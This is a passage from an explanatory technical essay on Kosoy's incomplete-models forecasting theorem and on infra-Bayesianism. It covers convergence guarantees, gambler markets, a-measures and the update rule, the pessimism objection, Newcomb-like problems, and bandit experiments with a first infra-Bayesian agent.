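The distance is a version of the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric. It is the largest difference between the expected values that two distributions give to the same quantity, over all quantities that are neither too large nor too sensitive to small changes in the sequence. In the copied-bits example, a change to a bit counts 2^k times less if the bit is k places further into the future. If the next bit should be a copy and the forecast is at distance 0.001 from the copying model, the definition limits the probability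 of a failed copy as follows.

| Position of the copied bit | Largest forecast probability of a failed copy |
|---|---|
| next | 0.2% |
| 3rd from now | 0.5% |
| 5th | 1.7% |
| 7th | 6.5% |
| 9th | 25.7% |
| 11th | no limit |

As the distance shrinks, the limits tighten, and the forecast probability of a correct copy at any fixed number of steps ahead converges to 1.

Kosoy rescales the metric after each observation. Without rescaling, any two forecasts consistent with the data would get closer simply because they agree about a growing past, and the theorem would be trivial. The theorem allows any choice of scales, so the period over which the forecast must be reliable can be long and grow with n. But one has to fix the scales in advance, and the forecaster depends on them.

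Bayesian learners have a stronger guarantee when the truth is among their hypotheses. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that their forecasts then converge to the truth in total variation, a result known as merging of opinions. The largest difference in the probability of any event goes to 0, even for events that depend on the whole infinite future. Suppose a forecaster is always certain that the copying will continue for the next n bits and then fail. Its forecasts converge to the copying model in Kosoy's sense, because the predicted failure keeps moving further away. In total variation they stay at the maximum distance of 1, because the forecaster gives probability 0 to "the copying never fails", which has probability 1 under every member of the model. *Learning incomplete models using dominant markets*, an earlier write-up of the proof, left open whether Kosoy's theorem also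 holds for total variation.

### Gamblers for every model

The forecaster sells any bet at the expected payoff that its own forecast gives. If a bet pays β(x) when the sequence is x, the gambler's profit is

β(x) − E_F[β].

Suppose the forecast gives a correct copy a probability of 70%. If the copying model is true, a gambler who buys a ticket on the copy for 70 cents is certain to make 30 cents. For the noisy sensor, suppose the forecast gives the first reading a probability of 4%. A ticket on that reading costs 4 cents and has an expected value of at least 10 cents under every distribution in the model, so the gambler gains at least 6 cents per ticket on average, though most tickets lose.

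The Hahn–Banach separation theorem shows that such a bet always exists. In geometric terms, it says that a flat boundary can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it. Here the point is the forecast, and the boundary corresponds to a quantity whose expected value is higher under every member of the set than under the forecast. If the forecast is at distance r from the model and the gambler tolerates a distance of ε, Kosoy constructs a bet whose payoff is never larger than r − ε in either direction and whose expected profit is at least

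½ × (r − ε) × r

under every member. The expected profit is therefore at least ε/2 times the maximum size of the payoff. The bet shrinks to nothing as r approaches ε, which keeps the gambler's orders continuous.

The set of distributions must be convex. Suppose a model contained only two distributions, one giving a coin a 25% chance of heads and the other a 75% chance. Against a forecast of 50%, a bet on heads loses under the first and gains under the second, so no bet profits under both. Betting can therefore only push the forecast into the convex set that contains both distributions and all their weighted averages.

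The forecaster uses a fixed-point argument to choose its forecast, as a logical inductor does. Kosoy combines all the gamblers into one and looks for a distribution that puts all its probability on outcomes where the combined bet pays the most. The Kakutani-Glicksberg-Fan theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists. At that forecast, the price of the combined bet equals its highest possible payoff, so the gamblers as a group cannot make a profit. Budgets limit how much each gambler can lose, and therefore how much any one of them can gain.

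A simplified market shows how the forecast comes to favor a true model over a false one. Suppose the copying model has a rival in which every second bit is the opposite of the one before. Let q be the forecast probability of a copy. The copying gambler buys 1 − q tickets on a copy, and the rival gambler buys q tickets on a failure. Their combined bet pays 1 − q if the bit is a copy and q if it is not. The forecast can spread its probability over both outcomes only if these amounts are equal, so q is 1/2. If the bits do copy, the copying gambler gains 25 cents on each pair and the rival gambler loses 25 cents. Kosoy's proof uses versions of each gambler with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the version with budget b a weight of 1/b³. With equal weights for the two models and budgets in dollars, q stays at 50% for four pairs, rises to about 86% for the next eight and 94% for roughly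 eighteen more, and then reaches 97%.

Random losses cannot ruin a gambler whose model is true. If the sensor gives the first reading exactly 10% of the time, 100 tickets at 4 cents earn $6 on average, with a standard deviation of $3. With 10,000 tickets, the average profit is $600 and the standard deviation only $30. Kosoy proves that, with probability 1, the gambler's losses stay bounded, and its winnings grow without limit if its total stakes do. To limit its risk, the gambler bets only when the best and worst possible results of its earlier bets differ by at most 1. The forecaster prevents unlimited winnings, so the total stakes must be finite, and the forecast ends up within ε of the model or arbitrarily close to that range. With one gambler for each model and each of the tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the distance between the forecast and any true model converges to 0.

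### How this differs from logical induction

| | Logical induction | Incomplete models |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | a price for each sentence | a distribution over infinite sequences |
| What settles bets | theorems | observations, which may be random |
| Who bets | all efficient traders | gamblers for a chosen list of models |
| Guarantee | no efficient trader exploits the prices | the forecast converges to every true model on the list |
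| Computation | a program produces the prices | the proof ignores computing time |

When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the result in *New paper* (2018), it emphasised that the method lets an agent make predictions about environments at least as complex as itself. This is possible because a simple set can contain a very complicated distribution. But Kosoy proves only that the forecaster exists, not that an agent with limited computing power could make these predictions.

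In both frameworks, the market publishes a single sharp forecast and uses sets only as hypotheses. The market must therefore assign a probability to each free bit in the copying example, even though the copying model allows any value. Like a logical inductor's prices, this probability does not show how much evidence supports it.

A forecaster that satisfies the theorem can still lead an agent to make bad decisions. Suppose the only model on the list is that each flip of a coin lands heads with some chance between 25% and 75%. The theorem allows the forecaster to say 75% forever while the true chance is 25%. An agent that maximises expected reward using this forecast would buy $1 tickets on heads for 60 cents each and lose 35 cents per ticket on average. An agent that followed the worst-case rule over the set would refuse to buy them. The forecaster could learn the true chance if the list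 also contained the precise hypothesis "25% heads", but incomplete models are meant for cases where no precise hypothesis is true.

*Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction*, an informal note that sketched the project, nevertheless proposed choosing policies by ordinary expected utility under the market's forecast. This avoids the plan reversals that come from updating a set of distributions and choosing by its worst case, but it also gives up the protection that worst-case choice provides.

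### Defensive forecasting and sleeping experts

The idea of choosing forecasts so that a gambler cannot win is older than logical induction. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, studied a game in which a player called Skeptic bets on one bit at a time. Before each forecast, Skeptic announces how many tickets S(p) it will buy at each possible price p, with negative numbers for sales. If S is continuous, the forecaster can always stop Skeptic from gaining by picking a price at which S(p) is 0 or, if there is none, by forecasting 1 when Skeptic would buy at every price and 0 when Skeptic would sell at every price. This works whatever the next bit is, so it requires no assumption about where the bits come from.

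In a test with 1,000 random bits, then 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, a defensive forecaster gave nearly the same forecasts as Laplace's rule for the random bits. When the zeros began, its probability for a 1 fell fairly quickly. Laplace's rule counts all past bits equally, so its probability for a 1 would still have been about 25% after all the zeros.

Kosoy's forecasts cover the whole future, while those of Vovk and colleagues cover a single bit. *Predictions as statements and decisions* extends defensive forecasting to whole distributions over more general outcomes, but still one round at a time. Kosoy adds bets that remain unsettled for many rounds and gamblers built from convex sets.

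*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives bounds on the error after a finite number of rounds in the simpler setting. The method keeps a running total of past errors for each of several chosen features, and picks each forecast so that the next error cannot reinforce these totals. Suppose one feature marks copied bits that follow a 1 and another marks copied bits that follow a 0. After 10,000 bits, half of them copies, the bound implies that the forecasts for copied bits are off by at most 2 percentage points on average. In fact the algorithm gets only one copied bit wrong, forecasting 1 the first time it has to copy a 0. When the forecast has to depend on the features in a more complicated way, binary search finds it in a few steps.

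Another method suits the copied bits even better. Freund, Schapire and colleagues introduced "sleeping experts", predictors that may abstain, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*. *Sleeping Experts*, a set of lecture slides from Royal Holloway, University of London, describes a sleeping expert as following the awake ones, so its weight does not change. A copying expert can sleep through the free bits. Whenever it is awake and right, its weight is multiplied by 1/q, where q is the probability the combined forecast gave the copy. No weight can exceed 1, so if an expert starts with a weight of 2^−20 and is always right, the combined forecast loses at most 20 bits on copied bits over all time.

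Kosoy acknowledges that the copied-bits example is a special case of sleeping experts if only the next observation matters. The market's advantage is that it can use models that describe an observation only partially. An awake expert has to give a probability to each possible value, so it cannot predict that the next number will be odd without dividing the probability between 1 and 3.

### Rates, computation and planning

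Kosoy's theorem gives no rate of convergence. In the simplified market above, the forecast took about 30 pairs to reach 97%, whereas a Bayesian with a precise version of each rival hypothesis would have been certain after the first pair.

Computation is a larger obstacle. *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, an informal note, observes that Bayesian inference is efficient for a modest number of efficiently computable hypotheses, but the market must solve a fixed-point problem even for a modest number of gamblers. Such problems are often as hard as any in the class PPAD, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. For incomplete models, the note suggests making each gambler's orders follow the downward slope of a convex function of the forecast. The forecaster then only has to minimise the sum of these functions. In the simplified market, the two functions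 are (1 − q)²/2 and q²/2, and their sum is smallest at q = 1/2, the same forecast as before. For a general incomplete model, the function would measure distance from the model's set of distributions, but the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance does not have a slope everywhere, and the note only outlines possible repairs.

*Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction* proposes using the forecasts for long-term planning. Methods that assume nothing about the environment have too little data to evaluate long plans, while a Bayesian who has learned a hypothesis can rely on it far into the future. Incomplete models were supposed to extend this advantage to environments that no precise hypothesis describes. Convergence in Kosoy's metric supports plans only as far ahead as the chosen scales reach. An agent also has to predict the results of actions it hasn't taken, which requires exploration,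 and the note does not solve that problem.

### Theorems as observations

A reasoner could treat each newly proved theorem as an observation. In *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, Kosoy (2017) describes learning from observations and learning from proofs as shrinking a set of possibilities. An observed bit removes the sequences that disagree with it, and a theorem removes the truth assignments that contradict it. The market is constructed the same way in both cases.

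Suppose a slow program outputs a number on each input, and the reasoner observes the outputs in order. If every output is 0, 1 or 2, the sequence fits the incomplete model "always 0, 1 or 2", and the forecast converges to this model even if the axioms don't prove that this pattern always holds. The reasoner may need forecasts long before the proofs arrive. If the nth proof appears on day 2^n, the reasoner has seen only nine proofs by day 1,000, so to forecast the 1,000th sentence it must forecast 991 observations ahead. The theorem can cover this case only if the scales are chosen to reach that far.

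The digits of π are a harder case. The model "each distant digit has a chance between 8% and 12% of being a 7" is false, though it seems suitable, because the digits are fixed. The true distribution gives probability 1 to a single sequence, so each digit's chance of being a 7 is either 0 or 1. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for this model, although a logical inductor's prices converge to 10 cents if the digits are pseudorandom.

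A model about whole blocks of digits can be true. Divide the digits into blocks of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on, and suppose the model is that between 5% and 15% of the digits in every block are sevens. If the digits were independent random draws, the probability of this holding for every block would be above 98%. If it does hold, and the scales reach to the end of each block, the forecaster's average probability for a 7 over the coming block must end up between about 5% and 15%. But the forecaster could meet this requirement by assigning a 7 probability 1 at every tenth digit and 0 at the others. To prevent this, the list would need similar models for every tenth digit and for many other selections of digits, which comes close to the definition of pseudorandomness that logical induction uses.

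The list could also contain a model whose only member is the sequence of digits of π. Because the theorem does not limit computing time, it would then require the forecast to approach certainty about every digit within the chosen period. A version useful for mathematics would need a list of models that a reasoner can test with little computation and a forecaster that runs in limited time. Even then, sentences that the axioms never settle would produce no observations, so no gambler could collect on a bet about one of them alone.

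## Infradistributions: belief and updating in infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the hypotheses of the incomplete models, which are convex sets of distributions, but replaces the betting market with the worst-case rule. If the true environment belongs to the set, an agent that follows this rule gets at least the reward it calculated for the worst member. An agent that trusts the market's single forecast has no such guarantee. The worst-case rule makes updating difficult, however. In the example of the urn with red, black and yellow balls, an agent that updated each distribution separately dropped its plan to bet on black as soon as it heard "not yellow".

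Appel and Kosoy published their solution in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under the names Diffractor and Vanessa. They now consider the sequence's notation obsolete and direct newcomers to Brittany Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. The solution attaches two numbers to each distribution in the set to preserve information that updating each distribution separately would discard.

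### A-measures and infradistributions

An a-measure (short for "affine measure") consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset c, neither of them negative. Let f be a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on how events turn out. The a-measure gives it the value

a(f) = λ × E_μ[f] + c.

The scale records how much probability μ assigned to what the agent has seen so far. The offset stores the value of branches that the agent's observations have ruled out.

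An infradistribution is a set Ψ of a-measures, and its lower expectation is the smallest value that any of them gives:

E_low(f) = min over a in Ψ of a(f).

The set must also be normalised, so that a reward of 0 in every case is worth 0 and a reward of 1 in every case is worth 1. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. Kosoy calls such infradistributions "crisp".

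Two different sets can have the same lower expectations, since adding an a-measure that never gives the lowest value leaves those expectations unchanged. Appel and Kosoy therefore add all such a-measures to each set, so that every state of belief corresponds to exactly one set. Some of the added members contain negative probabilities, but only with an offset large enough to keep every value at or above 0. The examples below do not use these members.

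One can also define an infradistribution without sets, as a rule that assigns a value to every reward function. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy called this the more elegant definition. For a single probability distribution, the rule is linear, so the value of an average of two rewards is the average of their values. For an infradistribution, the rule only has to be monotone (a better reward never has a lower value) and concave (the value of an average of two rewards is at least the average of their values). A duality theorem shows that the two definitions are equivalent. Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof of their 1989 theorem uses the same connection between concave functions and minima.

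### Weighted mixtures and Knightian unions

An agent with several hypotheses can combine them in two ways. If it has a prior weight w_i for each hypothesis, it forms a weighted mixture, whose lower expectation is the average

w_1 × E_low,1(f) + w_2 × E_low,2(f) + …

If an agent has no basis for weighting its hypotheses, it forms a Knightian union by putting all their a-measures into one set. The lower expectation is then the smallest of the hypotheses' lower expectations.

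Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin's chance of heads lies between 25% and 75%, and another is that it is exactly 60%. The mixture in the table gives each hypothesis a weight of one half.

| A ticket pays a dollar on | "25% to 75%" | "exactly 60%" | Weighted mixture | Knightian union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 25 cents | 60 cents | 42.5 cents | 25 cents |
| tails | 25 cents | 40 cents | 32.5 cents | 25 cents |

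The more precise hypothesis raises the value of both tickets in the mixture but has no effect in the union. An infra-Bayesian agent normally has a weighted prior over its hypotheses, much as a Bayesian has a prior over single distributions. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis and updates the weights as evidence comes in.

### The update rule

Suppose the agent has a plan whose reward is g, and it observes an event L. It updates each a-measure in two steps:

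- Restrict the measure to L. Outcomes outside L get probability 0, and the other probabilities stay as they were, so they may now add up to less than 1.
- Add to the offset the value that the measure gave to the rest of the plan, which is λ × E_μ[g outside L].

Finally, the agent normalises the whole set. It subtracts the lower expectation of the constant 0 from every value and divides by the difference between the lower expectations of 1 and 0. This changes the unit and the zero point but not the ranking of actions.

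Let b again be the probability of black in the urn, so yellow has probability 2/3 − b. Suppose yellow pays 1 and the agent learns "not yellow". The update leaves each member's probabilities for red and black unchanged and raises its offset from 0 to 2/3 − b.

| b | Red | Black | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
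| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Betting on black is worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 under every member. Betting on red is worth 1 − b, which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent bets on black, as it planned before the news.

If yellow pays 0, the offsets remain at 0. Betting on red is worth 1/3 and betting on black is worth b, which can be 0, so the agent bets on red, as it had planned. The constant 1 is worth only 1/3 before normalisation, so the agent multiplies everything by 3, and the values of the two bets become 1 and 0.

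The rule preserves every plan for the same reason. After the update, an action's value under an a-measure is its reward within L plus the stored value of the plan outside L. That sum equals the value that the complete plan containing the action had under the a-measure before the update. The minimum is taken over the same a-measures as before, so the ranking cannot change. A Bayesian doesn't need the offset, because with only one distribution it adds the same constant to every action's value.

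The scale would be misleading without the offset. Suppose one member gave the observation a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%. Under both, the agent would have earned 0.5 on average if it had seen something else. Given the observation, action A earns 0.8 under the first member and 0.1 under the second, while action B earns 0.1 under the first and 0.8 under the second.

| | Member that gave 50% | Member that gave 1% | Worst case |
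|---|---|---|---|
| A, scale only | 0.400 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| B, scale only | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| A, with offset | 0.650 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| B, with offset | 0.300 | 0.503 | 0.300 |

With the scale alone, the agent picks B, because the worst case always comes from the member that predicted the observation badly. The offsets add back the 0.25 and 0.495 that the members assigned to the other branch. The agent then picks A, which does well under the member that predicted the observation better.

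### Choices that depend on what did not happen

A drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choice depends on payoffs in a branch it knows did not occur. In the urn example, if yellow would have paid y, the worst-case value is 2y/3 for the plan to bet on black and 1/3 for the plan to bet on red. The agent therefore bets on black when y is above 1/2 and on red when it is below, even though yellow is no longer possible. It chooses as if the urn held 60 black balls when y is 1 and none when y is 0.

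The choice can also depend on what the agent would have done. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the agent sees a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In the first, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Suppose the coin has landed heads.

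| What the agent would have said after tails | Worst case of saying "heads" now | Worst case of saying "tails" now |
|---|---|---|
| "tails" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | 0.25 | 0 |

Two agents have seen the same coin land the same way. The one that would have answered sensibly after tails should now say "tails", and the one that would have answered badly should say "heads".

Even the weights on hypotheses depend on payoffs. For a single distribution, the update multiplies the prior weight by the probability of the observation, as Bayes's theorem requires. For a set, it multiplies the prior weight by the lower expectation of a reward of 1 within L minus the lower expectation of a reward of 0 within L, with the plan's reward g outside L in both cases. For the urn, this factor is 1 if yellow pays 1, and 1/3 if yellow pays 0. These are the highest and lowest probabilities of "not yellow" in the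 set. Suppose a rival hypothesis, with equal prior weight, says that the urn holds 30 balls of each colour, so that "not yellow" has probability 2/3. After "not yellow" is observed, theweight on the original hypothesis is 60% if yellow pays 1 and 33% if yellow pays 0.

Updating by Hanany and Klibanoff's consistent rules also depends on what the agent wants, but this dependence affects which members of the set are discarded. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps every member and stores the dependence in the offsets. Under either approach, someone with different interests could not use the agent's updated beliefs as a description of the urn. Two infra-Bayesian agents with different interests may disagree about which hypothesis has done better, even if they have the same hypotheses and evidence. A logical inductor's prices do not depend on what anyone wants, so two mathematicians with different stakes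 can consult the same market.

One reader of the 2020 introduction asked why an agent should listen to its past self once it knows how the coin landed. Kosoy replied that one could ask a Bayesian the same question, since a Bayesian's updated beliefs also depend on a subjective prior. Learning theory states its guarantees from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with that standpoint. This is a good reason for someone designing a learning algorithm, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know what colour the ball is.

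### Where the rule comes from and whether it is needed

Kosoy credits the update rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). Their formulation treats beliefs as rankings of actions and doesn't use a-measures, but Kosoy considers the result equivalent. In Kosoy's view, infra-Bayesianism is novel mainly because it combines imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory.

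That credit needs qualifying, because the maximum-likelihood rule that the 1993 paper defines for sets of distributions is not equivalent to the infra-Bayesian rule. Maximum likelihood keeps only the members that gave the observation the highest probability and applies Bayes's theorem to those. Hanany and Klibanoff count it among the rules that reverse plans. In the urn, it keeps only the member with b = 2/3, whatever yellow pays, so the agent bets on black in both games. That matches the advance plan when yellow pays 1 but contradicts it when yellow pays 0. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, which gives axioms for updating every member separately, credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with axioms for the Dempster–Shafer rule, which coincides with maximum likelihood for an important class of credal sets.

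Abram Demski and Kosoy disagree about how much depends on having such a rule. In *Job Offering*, which sought someone to explain infra-Bayesianism to a wider audience, Demski argued that logical induction and standard Bayesian theory can both limit errors of prediction, but that limiting errors of decision appears hard for them and infra-Bayesianism offers a systematic way to do it. In the discussion that followed, Demski added that generalising sets of probabilities until they had a good update rule "was necessary to make this work". Kosoy doubted this, answering that a good update rule is nice to have but good learning algorithms seem more important in practice.

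Kosoy seems right that the update rule isn't strictly necessary. An agent can choose its whole policy in advance by the worst-case rule and then carry it out without updating, and a guarantee about that policy would still hold. The practical objection is that a complete policy is enormous, since with 20 yes-or-no observations there are more than a million possible histories to plan for. An update rule lets the agent postpone some of its decisions, but it saves less work here than for a Bayesian, because to calculate the offsets the agent has to know how well its plan would have done in the branches it did not enter, under each member of the set.

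### Must a worst-case agent expect catastrophe?

The most common objection to the theory is that something terrible is always possible. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introductory essay, asked what happens if the set contains every possible environment. The commenter wrote that having to act as if in the worst possible world "would cause me to do some crazy things". Others asked about a stroke in the next few seconds, or a meteor coming through the ceiling. If every option has the same catastrophic worst case, the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

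Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and weights the hypotheses by a prior. Suppose an agent can either gamble or say goodbye to its friends. If life goes on as normal, gambling earns 0.6 and saying goodbye earns 0.1. If a meteor hits, gambling earns 0 and saying goodbye earns 0.01.

| | Normal life | Meteor | Knightian union | Mixture with 5% on the meteor |
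|---|---|---|---|---|
| gamble | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| say goodbye | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0955 |

The agent spends its life saying goodbye under the union and gambles under the mixture. In the mixture, a hypothesis that gives every action the same value, however low, adds the same constant to each action's total and so doesn't affect their ranking. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with weight w can change the difference in value between two actions by at most w.

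A hypothesis affects the agent's choice if the agent's actions change the outcome under it. One commenter imagined a hostile superintelligence that can do more damage when more energy is available, and wondered whether the agent would burn all the energy it could find. Appel worked out that the agent behaves normally if the weight on a normal world times the loss from burning energy there exceeds the weight on the hostile world times the gain from burning energy there. An ordinary Bayesian with these two hypotheses would make the same comparison.

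The reply answers the objection as long as the agent can assign weights to the possibilities it fears. It leaves open which possibilities should have weights and which should stay in a union, and the behaviour of the agent in the table depends entirely on that choice. Kosoy answers that the agent assumes the worst only about what is both unknown and unknowable. If a regularity is simple enough to be one of the agent's hypotheses, the agent can learn it and stop fearing that it will be violated.

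Kosoy was also asked why the agent should not assume the best case, which would be an equally simple rule. Kosoy answered that only the worst case, not an upper expectation, guarantees anything about what the agent will get.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before you arrived, a predictor called Omega put the million in the opaque box if and only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes, so it recommends taking both boxes, since their contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what it would be evidence for, and recommends taking only the opaque box. People who take only the opaque box leave with $1 million, and people who take both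 leave with $1,000.

The problem is hard to express as a reinforcement learning hypothesis, which gives the probability of each observation given the earlier actions and observations. But before the agent acts, Omega fills the box based on the agent's policy, the rule that determines the agent's action in every situation.

Infra-Bayesianism represents the dependence by evaluating each policy in its worst-case environment. The hypothesis contains a separate environment for each policy that Omega might have predicted, with the prediction fixed in advance, and does not specify which environment is the true one. If the agent ever contradicts the prediction, it receives an infinite reward. Diffractor and Vanessa call this the Nirvana trick.

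| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one box | $1 million | infinite | $1 million |
| take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent would get infinite reward if Omega's prediction were false, so an environment with a false prediction is never the worst case. The agent therefore plans as if Omega is always right, and takes one box. Nothing the agent observes will ever contradict the infinite reward, because Omega makes no mistakes.

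A later version replaces the infinite reward with an explicit contradiction. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of Gelb's series, uses "contributions", which are like distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a contradiction. The agent counts losses instead of rewards and minimises its largest expected loss. A contradiction adds no loss. In Newcomb's problem, the worst-case loss is 0 for taking one box and 1 for taking both.

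A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* suspected that this was just evidential decision theory with zero probability on worlds where Omega is wrong. The two agree on Newcomb's problem but disagree on XOR blackmail, another case in Gelb's article. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse. Evidential decision theory recommends paying once the letter arrives, because paying is then evidence that there are no termites. But the policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, since the owner gets the letter and pays in the 99% of cases without termites, while the policy of refusing costs $10,000. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the policies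 and refuses, as a causal decision theorist would.

Causal and evidential decision theory both fail in counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. After heads, paying gains you nothing, so an agent following either theory refuses. But a policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, while a policy of refusing earns nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because its choice after heads still depends on the excluded tails branch, and here that dependence earns it money on average.

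The method works only if the outcome does not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero, a condition Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. In one environment in the hypothesis, Omega predicts that the agent would take both, so the second box is empty. An agent that would have taken only the full box never sees it full there, so it never contradicts the prediction. The empty box is therefore a possible worst case for every policy, and the agent gains nothing by being disposed to take one box.

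The problem disappears if the box is sometimes full by accident, because a false prediction can then be exposed. On AXRP, Kosoy described adding randomness to the agent's actions for this purpose, and a version with infinitesimal probabilities. Kosoy called both "a little hacky" and was unsure whether an agent should have to succeed in such cases.

In the same interview, Kosoy described the problem of environments too complicated for the agent as logical uncertainty "phrased in a different way". Newcomb's problem illustrates the connection. To consider an action it provably won't take, a logical inductor has to divide one price near 0 by another. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this calculation because its hypothesis assigns a fixed value to every contradiction between prediction and action. But the agent can learn that Omega is reliable only if someone has already put that hypothesis into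 its prior.

### The first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The agent stores an infradistribution as a finite list of a-measures, which are the corners of the set and define it as a polygon's corners define the polygon. The update is linear, so it never creates a new corner. The agent can nest weighted mixtures and Knightian unions. In each round it calculates the lower expectation of every policy on a list, follows the best one, and updates on the result.

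In a check on four problems with two slot machines, or "arms", the agent used a single a-measure with an ordinary Bayesian prior inside it. Its choices and regret were identical to those of a Bayesian agent.

They then introduced Knightian uncertainty. The chance of a reward of 1 is between 30% and 70% on arm 1 and between 40% and 80% on arm 2, and an unknown, possibly hostile process picks new values within these ranges every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, while arm 1 guarantees only 0.3. Its regret relative to the better arm in each round is at most 0.3, which occurs when the chance is 70% on arm 1 and 40% on arm 2. An agent that always chose arm 1 could have a regret of 0.5 per round. The comparison favors the infra-Bayesian agent because the Bayesian opponents were certain of one extreme combination of chances.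 Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed values would also choose arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing in this test and stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 consistently gives higher rewards.

The most informative experiment includes a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 70% and the other with probability 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The reported losses are consistent with a 1% chance of this per pull and runs of 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more, but forms a Knightian union of the safe and risky worlds. The Bayesian agents also assign a prior probability to the risky world. "Greedy" agents choose the arm with the highest expected reward, while Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random from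 the posterior and acts as if it were true. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
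| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian whose prior is right. When nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6 out of 40, which corresponds to choosing the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. This illustrates the pessimism objection. The agent doesn't weight the risky world by its probability, so it can't discount the danger when that world is unlikely.

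A Bayesian falls into the trap only if it is very confident that the world is safe. In a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so a pull is worth about 0.7 − 10 = −9.3. In a safe world it is worth 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the other arm. Once a greedy Bayesian knows which arm pays more often, it avoids that arm if it thinks the world is more than 4% likely to be risky. The losing agents started at 1%. A Bayesian who was unsure and started at 50% would also have been cautious, so the experiment is better evidence that infra-Bayesianism protects against a confident mistake than that it beats Bayesian reasoning in general.

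For Newcomb's problem, they put $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and varied the predictor's accuracy α from 50% (guessing) to 100%. Taking one box earns 10α on average, and taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so the two are equal at α = 55%. In simulations of 1,000 episodes for each accuracy, the agent took both boxes below that point and one box above it, which is optimal. Calculating the expected reward of each policy gives the same answer. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and its beliefs never changed, so this experiment tests the choice between policies, not the updating of infradistributions. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also found the best policy in other games against predictors, some of which require the agent to randomise.

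The implementation covers only stateless problems, in which an action doesn't affect the situations the agent will face later, and it requires few outcomes and few hypotheses. Regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. None of the experiments compares the infra-Bayesian update with updating each distribution separately, so the update that distinguishes infradistributions from credal sets is supported by worked examples and proofs but not by experiments. Aryal and colleagues name decisions with several steps as the next goal, the kind in which plan reversals occur.

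## What infra-Bayesian learners can be proved to achieve, and at what computing cost

When Aryal and colleagues tested their agent against a hostile process, it started with the correct range for each arm's probabilities, so it had nothing to learn. An agent usually starts with many candidate sets of probabilities and must learn from experience which one is true.

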